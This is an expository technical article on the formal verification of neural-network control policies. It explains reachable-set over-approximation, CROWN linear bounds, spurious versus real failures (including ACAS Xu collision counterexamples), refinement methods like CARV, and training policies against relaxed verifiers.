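# Relaxed verification of learned control policies that fail their safety specification

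## What it means when a trained policy fails verification

A control policy is a function that takes the state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and returns a control action, such as a steering angle or a thrust. A learned policy is usually a neural network whose weights come from training, often by reinforcement learning, rather than from an engineer's derivation. Simulation shows fairly well how such a policy tends to behave, but it cannot rule out a crash from a starting state that nobody simulated. Researchers therefore also attempt formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that covers every starting state in a given set. They mostly train first and verify afterwards, and the proof attempt often fails, either because the policy is unsafe or because the calculation is too coarse to show that a safe policy is safe.

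### The closed loop and its specification

The policy's action changes the state, and the new state becomes the policy's next input. In discrete time, with f as the model of the system under control (the plant), this gives

x(t+1) = f(x(t), policy(x(t))).

The closed loop is the policy and the plant analysed together over time. A specification states precisely what the closed loop must satisfy, including the starting states and the time span. A common kind is the reach-avoid specification, which Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, write as two conditions: from every starting state the system enters the goal set at some step up to T, and no trajectory touches the unsafe set at any step up to T. Their running example is a model of a car that starts about ten units from its goal and has 50 steps to arrive. Its starting position may vary by 0.05 in each direction,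 and its heading and speed by 0.01 each. A proof would cover only those starts and those 50 steps, so it would not apply to a car that begins one unit to the side.

Invariance has no such time limit. An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. Checking a single step is enough, because if every state in the set has its successor in the set, the system stays there forever. Some methods instead look for a certificate, a function of the state whose properties, once checked, imply that the closed loop is safe or reaches its goal.

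Most checks of this kind use reachable sets. The reachable set at step t contains every state the closed loop can be in at that step, from the given starting states. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) requires that no reachable set overlap the unsafe region and that the last one lie wholly inside the goal. This is a little stricter than the condition above, which lets different starts arrive at different times. Exact reachable sets would make the check simple geometry, but they are impractical to compute for most loops with a neural network in them. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set, such as a box, that provably contains the whole reachable set. If the box misses the obstacle, so does every real trajectory, but if they overlap, the overlap may contain no reachable states.

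In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish step-wise verification, which concerns a single decision, from multi-step verification. Suppose a robot can go forward, left or right, and an obstacle stands directly ahead. The step-wise check tests whether "forward" gets the highest score for any sensor reading within the noise range. Any general-purpose network verifier can run this check, and it doesn't need f, the model of the robot's motion. The multi-step check tests whether any trajectory ends in a collision, which requires f and takes far more computation. A policy can pass the step-wise check at every step and still collide with something because small errors compound. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini found no standard benchmarks for multi-step tools, so the tools' published results are hard to compare.

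### Sound, complete and relaxed verifiers

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. It is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. No sound verifier can therefore certify a policy that violates its specification, however much computation it uses. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) point this out in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, a paper on training policies that a verifier can check with little computation.

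Complete verification is computationally hard. Most of the networks at issue use the activation function ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. For one pass through such a network, deciding whether some input in a given set leads to an output in another given set is NP-complete, and known exact methods need exponential time in the worst case. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024), Schilling and Zimmermann prove that when the network runs in a loop with a plant and there is no time limit, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for all systems. The plant in their proof simply returns the network's output as the next state. Three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers are enough for the network to reproduce one step of a two-counter machine, a minimal kind of computer whose halting problem is undecidable,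 so the loop can run any program. For some classes of plant, a search will eventually confirm that a bad state is reachable if one is, but it may never stop if none is.

The undecidability theorem covers the whole class of systems, so a particular loop may well have an invariant set that proves it safe forever. The theorem also doesn't apply to finite time spans. With a fixed number of steps and piecewise-linear dynamics, the copies of the loop compose into one large piecewise-linear function, which makes the problem decidable, though solving it can take a lot of computation.

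Much practical work therefore relies on a relaxed verifier, which is fast because it replaces the exact calculation with simpler bounds. It is incomplete but sound, so its positive answers are still proofs. The simplest form is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest values each quantity can take. Linear bound propagation is tighter and forms the core of α,β-CROWN, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank first of thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN also uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into pieces and bounds each one.

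### How CROWN bounds a network

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN for image classifiers in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. A network alternates between weighted sums and activation functions. Only the activation functions are difficult to bound, because the maximum of a linear function over a box has a closed formula. CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines over the range of inputs the neuron can receive.

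Let z be the input of a ReLU neuron, with l ≤ z ≤ u. If l is at least 0, the neuron passes z through unchanged and both lines equal z. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0 and so are both lines. Neither case loses anything. The loss comes from neurons whose range straddles zero, with l < 0 < u, where the lines are

az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU curve, (l, 0) and (u, u). Its gap from the curve is widest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l); for l = −1 and u = 3, that is 0.75. The lower line runs through the origin, and any slope a between 0 and 1 is valid. The area between that line and the curve is al²/2 + (1 − a)u²/2. This is linear in a, so the area is smallest at a = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and at a = 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues use this rule.

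CROWN then works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces every neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and every neuron with a negative weight by its lower line, which gives a linear expression in the layer before. Repeating this down to the input gives one linear function that lies on or above the true output everywhere in the input set. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives the lower bound. Over a box with centre c and half-width ε in every direction, the maximum of such a function is its value at c plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The ranges l and u come from the same procedure, run on each layer in turn, starting with the first. For m layers of n neurons, the computation time grows as m²n³. In 2018, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network of over 10,000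 neurons, while the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours for a network of 300.

A two-neuron example shows the strength and the weakness of CROWN. The neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Their sum is |x|, which lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic puts each neuron in [0, 1] and therefore the sum in [0, 2]. CROWN adds the upper lines (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, the x terms cancel, and the upper bound is exactly 1. The difference h₁ − h₂ equals x. CROWN uses the lower line −ax for h₂, so its upper bound on the difference is (x + 1)/2 + ax, which peaks at 1 + a. With a = 0, the bound is 1, which is exact. With a = 1, which the smallest-area rule selects here, the bound is 2, worse than the 1 that interval arithmetic gives. No fixed rule for choosing the slope gives the best result for every bound, and a later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes for each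 bound by gradient ascent.

### From one time step to the next, and why the bounds widen

We can extend this to the closed loop by bounding the action first and then adding its range to the range of the state, but the resulting bounds can be too loose. Loose bounds can cause a spurious failure, which is a failed check on a system that satisfies its specification. For a one-dimensional example, let x₁ = x₀ + u, where u now stands for the action, let x₀ lie in [0.8, 1.2], and let the specification require that x₁ be at most 0.7. If the policy is u = −0.5x₀, then x₁ = 0.5x₀, so the true range of x₁ is [0.4, 0.6] and the specification holds. Interval arithmetic puts u in [−0.6, −0.4] and adds the two ranges, which gives [0.2, 0.8]. The check fails because the upper end exceeds 0.7. That upper end pairs the highest state, 1.2, with the weakest action, −0.4, but the policy outputs −0.4 only at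 x₀ = 0.8.

Everett and colleagues avoid this loss by keeping the action as a linear function of the state. They take CROWN's upper or lower line for the policy, depending on the sign of the action's coefficient in the dynamics, and substitute it into the equation for the next state. Only then do they maximise over the current set. In the example, the substitution gives 0.5x₀ and an upper bound of 0.6, so the check passes. For a real network the lines are not exact, so the bound is still somewhat loose. The output is a box or a polytope (a region with flat faces) that contains all possible next states, and it becomes the starting set for the next step.

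The next calculation therefore treats any unreachable states in that set as reachable. In the one-dimensional loop, the actual state shrinks towards zero, but the range computed with interval arithmetic grows by half at every step.

| Step | True range | Interval arithmetic | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] | 1 |
| 1 | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.2, 0.8] | 3 |
| 2 | [0.2, 0.3] | [−0.2, 0.7] | 9 |
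| 3 | [0.1, 0.15] | [−0.55, 0.8] | 27 |

The last column gives over-approximation error, which *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) defines as the size of the computed set divided by the size of the true set.

Better bounds within a step slow this growth but do not end it, because a box cannot represent how the state variables depend on each other. If a system rotates a square by 45 degrees at each step, the square returns to its original position after eight steps. But the smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has sides √2 times as long, so if each box is the starting point for the next rotation, the eighth has sides 16 times the original length. This is called the wrapping effect. In a neural loop the error also compounds, because a wider box widens the range [l, u] at each neuron, more of these ranges straddle zero, and the gap under each upper line grows. Lost dependencies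 also affect invariance checks, even though these take only one step. Under the policy u = −0.5x the set [−1, 1] is invariant, since the loop halves every state, but interval arithmetic returns [−1.5, 1.5] as its image and cannot confirm the invariance.

One way to limit the growth is to compute the set two or more steps ahead in a single calculation that contains several copies of f, without putting a box around the set at each intermediate step. Sidrane and Tumova call these symbolic queries, and call one-step calculations concrete queries. In the example, a three-step symbolic query finds x₃ = 0.125x₀ and the exact range. But if an exact encoding needs m variables for one step, the worst-case computation for n steps grows like 2 to the power nm. Their algorithm therefore mixes the two kinds of query within a time limit. On models of a pendulum, an oscillator and a car, it matched the error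 of an earlier hand-tuned mixture in 20 to 70 percent less time. Since the true reachable sets of these models can't be computed, they measured error against a box around a million sampled states. That box can only be too small, so the reported errors tend to be slightly too high.

### Three reasons for a failed check

The policy may really violate its specification. If the policy in the example were u = −0.2x₀, then x₁ would be 0.8x₀, the true range would be [0.64, 0.96], and every start above 0.875 would break the limit. The convincing evidence for a real violation is a counterexample, a concrete starting state from which the specification fails. Simulating one step from x₀ = 1.2 gives 0.96, which demonstrates the violation without any argument about bounds.

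Verification may also fail because the bounds are too loose, as they were for u = −0.5x₀. A relaxed verifier's output can look the same in this case as it does when the policy is unsafe. Interval arithmetic gives [0.2, 0.8] for the safe policy and [0.56, 1.04] for the unsafe one, and both ranges straddle the limit. The result is conclusive only when the whole range lies on one side of the limit, so a relaxed verifier can also prove a violation. For the unsafe policy and starts in [1.0, 1.2], interval arithmetic gives [0.76, 1.0], which is entirely above the limit, so every one of those starts fails.

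The third possibility is that the verifier runs out of computing time. An exact verifier may have to consider both the active and inactive states of each neuron whose range straddles zero, and 30 such neurons allow more than a billion combinations. A timeout is not evidence that the policy is safe or unsafe. In practice, loose bounds and too little time are hard to separate, because more time allows tighter bounds. For example, splitting the safe policy's starting range at 1.0 gives upper ends of 0.6 and 0.7, and both halves pass.

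The scoring at the 2026 competition reflects this division fairly well. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for a timeout, an error or "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The standard for "correct" is not exact, though. Many verifiers assume the network computes with exact real numbers, while the running network rounds. Ladner and colleagues gave full points to a counterexample whose output met the constraints only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but did not let it overturn another tool's proof. A closed-loop proof also depends on the larger assumption that f describes the real system.

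### A relaxed verifier and a weakened guarantee

The two policies need different remedies. The policy u = −0.5x₀ meets the specification, and verification fails only because the check is too loose. A tighter relaxed verifier that keeps the link between u and x₀ proves the full original claim that x₁ is at most 0.7 for every x₀ in [0.8, 1.2]. This proof is no weaker for needing little computation, and a proof by interval arithmetic would have been equally valid had it succeeded.

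A better verifier cannot help with u = −0.2x₀, because the policy itself violates the specification. One option is to retrain the policy. Another is to add a backup controller, a separately justified controller that takes over when the policy's action is not known to be safe. The third is to prove a weakened guarantee, which covers fewer steps or fewer starting states than the original specification, or holds with a probability below one. For this policy, the largest set of starting states for which the requirement still holds is [0.8, 0.875].

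Both kinds of loss can occur in the same proof. Suppose the verifier applies interval arithmetic to a single box of starts from 0.8 to b. The weakest action in that box is −0.16, so the upper end of x₁ is b − 0.16, and the check passes only for b up to 0.86. The certified claim therefore covers [0.8, 0.86]. Starts between 0.86 and 0.875 are safe but unproved, and a tighter calculation would prove them safe. Starts above 0.875 violate the requirement under this policy, so no verifier can certify them. A probabilistic claim is also possible, but it requires an assumption about how the starts are distributed. If they are uniformly distributed over [0.8, 1.2], the requirement holds with probability 0.075/0.4, or just under 19 percent. That figure does not hold if the real starts cluster near 1.2.

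## Separating real violations from loose bounds: a collision-avoidance network and a simulated quadrotor

After a failed check, researchers first need to know whether the policy really violates its specification. The neural networks in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, failed a closed-loop check because they do steer aircraft into collisions. The policies of several simulated robots, including a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), failed only because the bounds were too loose, and a better calculation proved the original claim in full.

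### What the ACAS Xu networks had to guarantee

ACAS Xu is meant for unmanned aircraft. It gives its own aircraft, the ownship, one of five advisories every second: strong left, weak left, weak right, strong right or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The original design stored the advisories in a large table. Researchers compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same altitude.

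These networks became a popular benchmark for verifiers, but most studies proved properties of a single network call. One such property requires a turn advisory whenever the other aircraft, the intruder, is directly ahead and approaching. A network can pass this step-wise check and still cause a collision, because the turn may come too late or a later advisory may undo it.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed-loop claim instead. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, on any headings. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. The two must never come within 500 feet horizontally while at the same altitude.

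The analysis assumes favourable conditions. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors have no noise. A real system would have to cope with manoeuvring intruders, delays and noise, so a safety proof under these assumptions would be fairly limited. But a collision under them is strong evidence against the networks, because they fail in conditions that should be easy.

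Bak and Tran also check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close 2,400 feet between checks, and the collision zone is 1,000 feet wide, so they could pass through it undetected. Enlarging the sets could extend the method to continuous time, but the published proofs cover only the one-second instants.

### Rounding the state and working backwards

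Bak and Tran round the state to the centre of a grid cell before the network receives it, which is called state quantization, so they don't need to bound the networks. On their coarsest grid, a cell is 500 feet wide in each position coordinate, 100 feet per second in each speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. All states in a cell get the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once, whatever its size or architecture. However, a proof covers the rounded system, which differs slightly from the original.

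The search runs backwards from the collision states, which takes fewer pieces than covering all the states in which the aircraft might meet. On the coarsest grid, the collision states fill 4 position cells, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds and 240 headings. Multiplying by the 5 possible previous advisories, and by 2 for whether the altitude gap is closing or already zero, gives 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece S, the algorithm repeats these steps:

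1. Compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Under a fixed advisory the motion is linear, so this set is e^(−A)S, where the matrix A depends on the turn rate. No over-approximation enters at this step.
2. Run the network at every grid cell that this earlier set touches, and keep only the cells where it outputs the advisory assumed in step 1.
3. Stop if no cells remain, because this piece then has no predecessors. If a remaining cell lies beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system has a path from a valid start to a collision. Otherwise, go back another second.

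A collision in the rounded system may not happen in the original one, so Bak and Tran pick a point inside the unsafe set of starting states and simulate the original networks from there, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the point is a counterexample. Otherwise, Bak and Tran halve the cell sizes for position, speed and heading in turn and search again.

The unsafe policy u = −0.2x₀ from the earlier example, where x₁ = x₀ + u must be at most 0.7, shows why this refinement helps. Suppose one cell covers starts from 0.8 to 0.9. Every start in it gets the action for 0.85, which is −0.17, so the rounded system breaks the limit for starts above 0.87. Some of these violations are caused only by rounding. Without rounding, a start of 0.872 leads to 0.6976, which is allowed, while a start of 0.885 leads to 0.708, which is a real violation. After the cell is halved, starts from 0.85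 to 0.9 get the action for 0.875, and the rounded system breaks the limit exactly where the original does, above 0.875.

Bak and Tran prove that repeated refinement eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a real counterexample. The argument is most practical when a whole ball of starting states follows the same advisories to a collision, because some grid cell will eventually fit inside the matching set of collision states. Otherwise, it relies on refining the grid to the computer's numerical precision. A safety proof for the rounded system doesn't carry over to the original, because the network may output one advisory at the centre of a cell and another elsewhere in it.

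### Real collisions, and a proof for fast aircraft only

The attempt to prove safety for all speeds failed within about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The coarsest grid was enough to find real collisions, since the aircraft also collided when Bak and Tran replayed the starts with the original networks. In one case, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying case, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the advisories turn it back into that path. Designers often evaluate such systems by counting near-collisions in many simulations with and without the system, but a good score doesn't rule out collisions that the system itself causes.

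Many of the counterexamples paired a slow ownship with a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next tried to prove a weaker guarantee. They proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, using position and speed cells half as wide as before. The proof covered 3.7 million pieces and took about 32 minutes. These speeds are close to the speed of sound at sea level, roughly 1,100 feet per second, so the guarantee is of little use for ordinary drones.

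They then tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second. The rounded system failed, and this time they had to refine the grid before they found a collision in the original system. It occurred at 964.1 feet per second, so no guarantee for the original networks can include that speed. Limiting the intruder's speed instead didn't help, because they found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390.1 feet per second. A few seconds before that collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder wraps from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network, and Bak and Tran suspect that this caused the collision.

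Random simulation missed collisions at high ownship speeds. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of 17.07 collisions per batch, or about one in 88,000 runs. The fastest ownship in any of these collisions flew at 452.3 feet per second, while the backward search found a same-altitude collision at 881.6 feet per second. Someone relying on the simulations might have concluded that 500 feet per second was fast enough to be safe. Collisions were rarer when the altitude gap was closing, at about one in 21 million runs.

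The proof for fast aircraft would apply directly if engineers built the rounding into the aircraft's software. Bak and Tran suggest this as a route to certification, though it usually makes control slightly worse. The proof would still assume that intruders fly straight and sensors are perfect.

### Refining only where a bound touches an obstacle

*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) addresses spurious failures. Its method, CARV, uses CROWN's linear bounds to compute a box around the reachable set at each time step. It combines fast one-step bounds with symbolic bounds, which cover several steps at once and are tighter but take more time and memory.

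Another way to tighten the bounds is to split the starting set and bound each part separately, but the number of parts multiplies with every state variable. Ten intervals per variable make 100 boxes for two variables and a million for six. An option that takes less computation is to use one-step bounds for most steps and a symbolic calculation on a fixed schedule, such as every ten steps. All of these methods use computation to tighten boxes that may be nowhere near an obstacle.

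A loose box is acceptable if it contains no unsafe state, so CARV computes one-step boxes until one overlaps the unsafe region. It then tries a symbolic calculation from a recent box that it has already refined. If there is no such box, or if the overlap remains, it goes back to the starting set and works forward in long symbolic jumps, up to a maximum length that the user chooses. Once the overlap is gone, it returns to one-step bounds. If the jumps don't remove the overlap, CARV reports that it could not verify safety.

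Rober and How first tested this on a double integrator, a simple model in which the state is position and velocity and the policy sets the acceleration. Both position and velocity had to stay within limits for 30 steps. The one-step boxes first crossed a limit at step 5. A symbolic calculation from the starting set removed the overlap, and CARV then verified all 30 steps.

The second model is a ground robot that has to avoid two circular obstacles for 52 steps. Its state is two position coordinates and a heading. Splitting worked only with 6 × 6 × 18 boxes, which took 33,696 one-step calculations and all 32 GB of the computer's memory. Fully symbolic bounds ran out of memory after 40 steps and 390 seconds. For CARV, one-step bounds were enough until step 35, when a box touched the second obstacle and triggered the refinement.

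The quadrotor result comes from a later thesis proposal, *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2025). The quadrotor model has six state variables, and CARV was the only method that verified it. Rober gives no running times for splitting or for fully symbolic bounds.

| Method | Double integrator | Ground robot | 6D quadrotor |
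|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the starting set | 20.79 s, verified | 540.10 s, verified | not verified |
| Fully symbolic bounds | 29.42 s, verified | out of memory | not verified |
| Symbolic bounds on a fixed schedule | 1.77 s, not verified | 9.71 s, not verified | 35.41 s, not verified |
| CARV | 3.11 s, verified | 9.32 s, verified | 32.48 s, verified |

The fixed schedule did poorly partly because of its settings. On the ground robot, it failed with a symbolic step every ten steps but succeeded with one every eight. The eight-step schedule failed, however, when Rober and How enlarged the radius of each obstacle by only 0.002. Splitting still worked with an increase of 0.11, and CARV with 0.20 or 0.29, depending on the maximum length of its symbolic jumps. No method that uses boxes could have worked beyond 0.33, so 0.29 is close to the limit.

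When CARV succeeds, it proves the original avoidance claim, but it does not produce counterexamples, so its failures are inconclusive. For example, CARV failed on a ground robot when jumps were limited to six or seven steps, but verified the same robot at every tested limit from eight to 24.

### What the tools could settle in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition with a category for closed loops that contain neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which four tools attempted twelve benchmarks. Several benchmarks contain more than one instance, for example with different controllers or starting conditions. The tools attempted different selections of instances, so the totals below are not a ranking.

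| Tool | Instances listed | Verified | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

For ten of the twelve benchmarks, at least one tool reached a conclusion on every listed instance. Some of those conclusions were violations. For example, all three tools that tried the airplane controller found that it breaks its specification. The other two benchmarks were a cart that balances a pole, which CORA verified only for a smaller starting set, and a spacecraft docking task, which no tool verified in full. Sasaki and colleagues blame the cart's frequent control steps and the docking task's nonlinear safety condition.

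The conclusions also depend on how a tool models the system. immrax models the network as acting continuously, whereas the benchmarks update the action at fixed intervals. Under immrax's model the single-pendulum controller violates its specification, but the other three tools proved it safe with updates every 0.05 seconds. The report's table lists immrax's attitude-control result as a violation, while its text describes the result as a proof. In VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend, the specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose. The tools fixed one rule for choosing it, so their positive results cover less than the specification.

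Progress since 2025 has been mainly in speed. The four tools' results on the same twelve benchmarks are essentially unchanged, but JuliaReach cut its time for one double-pendulum controller from 40 minutes to 14. The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs.

### Search for a counterexample, refine, and only then weaken the claim

A search for a counterexample should come first because it is usually quick, and finding one proves that the controller violates its specification. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds to find a violation by one double-pendulum controller, starting from the highest value of each state variable. Proving the other controller safe took 14 minutes. CORA begins most benchmarks with random simulations. If one breaks the specification, CORA confirms the violation with a reachability calculation, since ordinary simulation has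 numerical errors. An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence, especially if the starting states are random. In ACAS Xu, the backward search found collisions at speeds where 150 million random runs had found none.

If no counterexample is found, it makes sense to refine the bounds or try another tool before weakening the claim. CORA could not determine whether the second double-pendulum controller was safe, but CROWN-Reach proved it safe in 67 seconds by splitting the starting set into 225 boxes.

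The competition's quadrotor benchmark, a different model with twelve state variables, shows that weakening the claim too early can give up a guarantee that another tool could prove. JuliaReach's bounds were too loose for the full starting set, so its developers proved the claim for a set one hundredth as wide in each of the six variables whose starting values vary. That smaller set has a trillionth of the original volume. CORA verified the full set in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach did so in just under an hour.

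A smaller claim is easier to justify when refining the bounds has not been enough to prove the full one, as is so far the case for the pole-balancing cart. CORA's proof for the cart covers starting ranges 40 percent as wide as the original ones in each of four variables, or about 2.6 percent of the volume. A smaller claim is also justified when the counterexample is real. Once the original networks had allowed a collision, Bak and Tran had no reason to keep refining their proof for all speeds, and could only change the networks or restrict the speeds.

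## Training policies for a relaxed verifier: unicycle and quadrotor navigation

Splitting, symbolic bounds and CARV all tighten the bounds around a fixed policy. Researchers can also change the policy until a fast check can prove it safe. Ordinary training doesn't optimise a policy to be easy to verify. In Rober's example, a policy learned to imitate an optimisation-based controller, and its simulated trajectories pass so close to a limit on one state variable that even slightly loose bounds would cross it. Training with a stricter limit would leave room for the bounds, but it is hard to know how much room they need, and too much would make the policy worse at its task.

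Chaudhury and colleagues instead run a relaxed verifier in every training iteration and train the policy on the result. They want a policy that a fast verifier can check, possibly while the system is running. A common alternative is to search for counterexamples during training and correct the policy on those states. They object that nobody knows which states to sample at each iteration, or how many.

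### Earlier ways to learn from a failed check

Training can use a failed check only if the failure is expressed as a number. *Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses distances to score safety and goal-reaching. If the computed reachable set overlaps the unsafe region, the safety score is minus the size of the overlap. Otherwise, it is the squared distance between the two sets. The goal score reverses the signs, so it is positive when the reachable set touches the goal and negative when it doesn't. Training adjusts the policy to make both scores positive.

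The computed set can touch the goal even when some or all starting states miss it, so the goal score does not guarantee goal-reaching. Wang and colleagues therefore finish by searching for a smaller set of starting states from which the verifier can prove the whole reach-avoid specification. Safety then holds for all the original starting states, but goal-reaching only for the smaller set.

Their method treats the verifier as a black box. It shifts the policy's parameters by a small amount p in one direction and then in the opposite one, computes a reachable set for each, and estimates the gradient as

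(score at θ + p − score at θ − p) / 2p,

where θ stands for the parameters. Doing this for each parameter separately takes two reachability calculations per parameter. The network that Chaudhury and colleagues later trained for a unicycle has 1,170 parameters, so each update would take 2,340 calculations. Shifting all parameters at once takes only two, but it reveals only how the score changes along that one direction.

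Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, obtained exact gradients for a different check. Their verifier searches for a barrier function, which is at most zero on every starting state and positive on every unsafe state. A third condition, on how the function changes over time, keeps it from becoming positive along any trajectory. If such a function exists, the system never reaches an unsafe state. When the search fails, the algorithm finds the smallest amount c by which the conditions must be loosened for a solution to exist. The derivative of c with respect to the policy's parameters gives a direction in which to change the policy to reduce c. When c = 0, the function satisfies the original conditions and certifies that the policy is safe.

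This method found certificates in most of its experiments. The certificates apply to a model whose unknown parameters the algorithm estimates during training, so they hold for the real system only to the extent that those estimates are accurate.

### Sending gradients through the bounds

Chaudhury and colleagues bring exact gradients to reachable sets. Their policy receives no reward from a simulated environment and learns only from the bounds. Given a box of starting states, a model f, a goal and some obstacles, the algorithm runs as follows:

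1. Initialise the policy with random weights.
2. Apply CROWN to one step of the closed loop, with the policy and f together, to turn the box of starting states into a box for step 1. Continue from that box in the same way up to step T.
3. Compute a loss from the corners of all these boxes.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's weights, and update the weights with Adam, a standard optimiser.
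5. Check whether the boxes meet the specification. Return to step 2 until training converges or reaches its iteration limit.

Step 4 works because CROWN's bounds are an explicit formula in the weights. For example, the upper line of a ReLU neuron has slope u/(u − l), and the weights of the earlier layers determine l and u. The chain rule carries the gradient back through the neurons and then through the earlier time steps. The software library auto_LiRPA computes bounds of this type and differentiates them automatically, so users can train networks to have particular bounds.

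Since CROWN starts each step from a fresh box, the wrapping effect still applies, but the gradient accounts for it. If an action at step 3 widens the box at step 20, the update will discourage that action.

The earlier one-dimensional example shows how this changes a policy. Again, x₁ = x₀ + u, x₀ starts in [0.8, 1.2], and x₁ must be at most 0.7. The policy is u = −kx₀, and training can change only k. Interval arithmetic, used as the verifier, gives x₁ an upper bound of 1.2 − 0.8k. Let the loss be the amount by which this bound exceeds 0.7. Its derivative with respect to k is −0.8, so with a step size of 0.1 each update raises k by 0.08.

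| Updates | k | Highest real x₁ | Computed upper end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.960 | 1.040 | unsafe, check fails |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.672 | 0.848 | safe, check fails |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.480 | 0.720 | safe, check fails |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.384 | 0.656 | safe, check passes |

The policy becomes safe after three updates. The other three only compensate for the loose verifier, and they make the action at x₀ = 1.2 larger in magnitude than safety requires, changing it from −0.53 to −0.82. A verifier that keeps the link between u and x₀, as CROWN does, would have passed the policy after the third update. Training can adapt a policy to a loose verifier, but it may make the policy more cautious or more aggressive than the task requires.

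### The losses and their signs

Write lo(t,i) and hi(t,i) for the lower and upper ends of the box at step t in state variable i, and g for the centre of the goal. The symbol Σ means a sum, Π a product, and ‖·‖ the ordinary length of a vector. The goal loss is the distance from the centre of each box to the goal:

goal = Σₜ ‖(hi(t) + lo(t))/2 − g‖.

Because the sum runs over all steps, a policy that arrives early gets a lower loss than one that arrives at the last step. However, the centre does not depend on the size of the box, so a huge box centred on the goal would score perfectly.

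The overlap loss measures how much of each box lies in a region that extends 0.5 from its centre in each direction:

overlap = Σₜ Πᵢ max(min(hi(t,i), g(i) + 0.5) − max(lo(t,i), g(i) − 0.5), 0).

For an obstacle, the obstacle's centre replaces g. When a box and the region don't touch, the overlap and its gradient are both zero. This is harmless for obstacles, although the overlap term doesn't reward the policy for keeping a margin. For the goal, the overlap term has no effect until the boxes reach the region, so the goal loss has to move them there.

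The volume loss makes the boxes smaller:

volume = Σₜ Πᵢ (hi(t,i) − lo(t,i)).

This loss rewards a smaller box whether the policy brings trajectories closer together or the bounds get tighter. The loss depends on a reasonably good verifier. In the one-dimensional example, interval arithmetic gives x₁ a width of 0.4(1 + k), so a volume penalty would push k towards zero, which means no control. If the verifier tracks how u depends on x₀, the width is 0.4(1 − k) for k up to 1, and the same penalty usefully pushes k towards 1. Volume is also an imperfect measure of collision risk, since a 4 by 0.01 box has a smaller volume than a 0.3 by 0.3 box but is more likely to hit something.

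The invariance loss penalises movement of the box's corners from a chosen step t_inv onwards:

invariance = Σₜ (‖hi(t+1) − hi(t)‖ + ‖lo(t+1) − lo(t)‖), for t from t_inv to T.

If it reaches zero, the box maps into itself and is an invariant set. A small positive value is inconclusive, because the next box may be slightly smaller or slightly larger.

Training minimises a total loss that is a weighted sum, so overlap with the goal should have a negative weight and overlap with obstacles a positive one. Half of the weights Chaudhury and colleagues print have the opposite sign.

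| Experiment | Goal overlap | Obstacle overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, obstacle avoidance | +20 | −15 |
| Unicycle, volume comparison | −15 | not used |
| Unicycle, invariance | +15 | +20 |
| Quadrotor | −50 | separate penalties |

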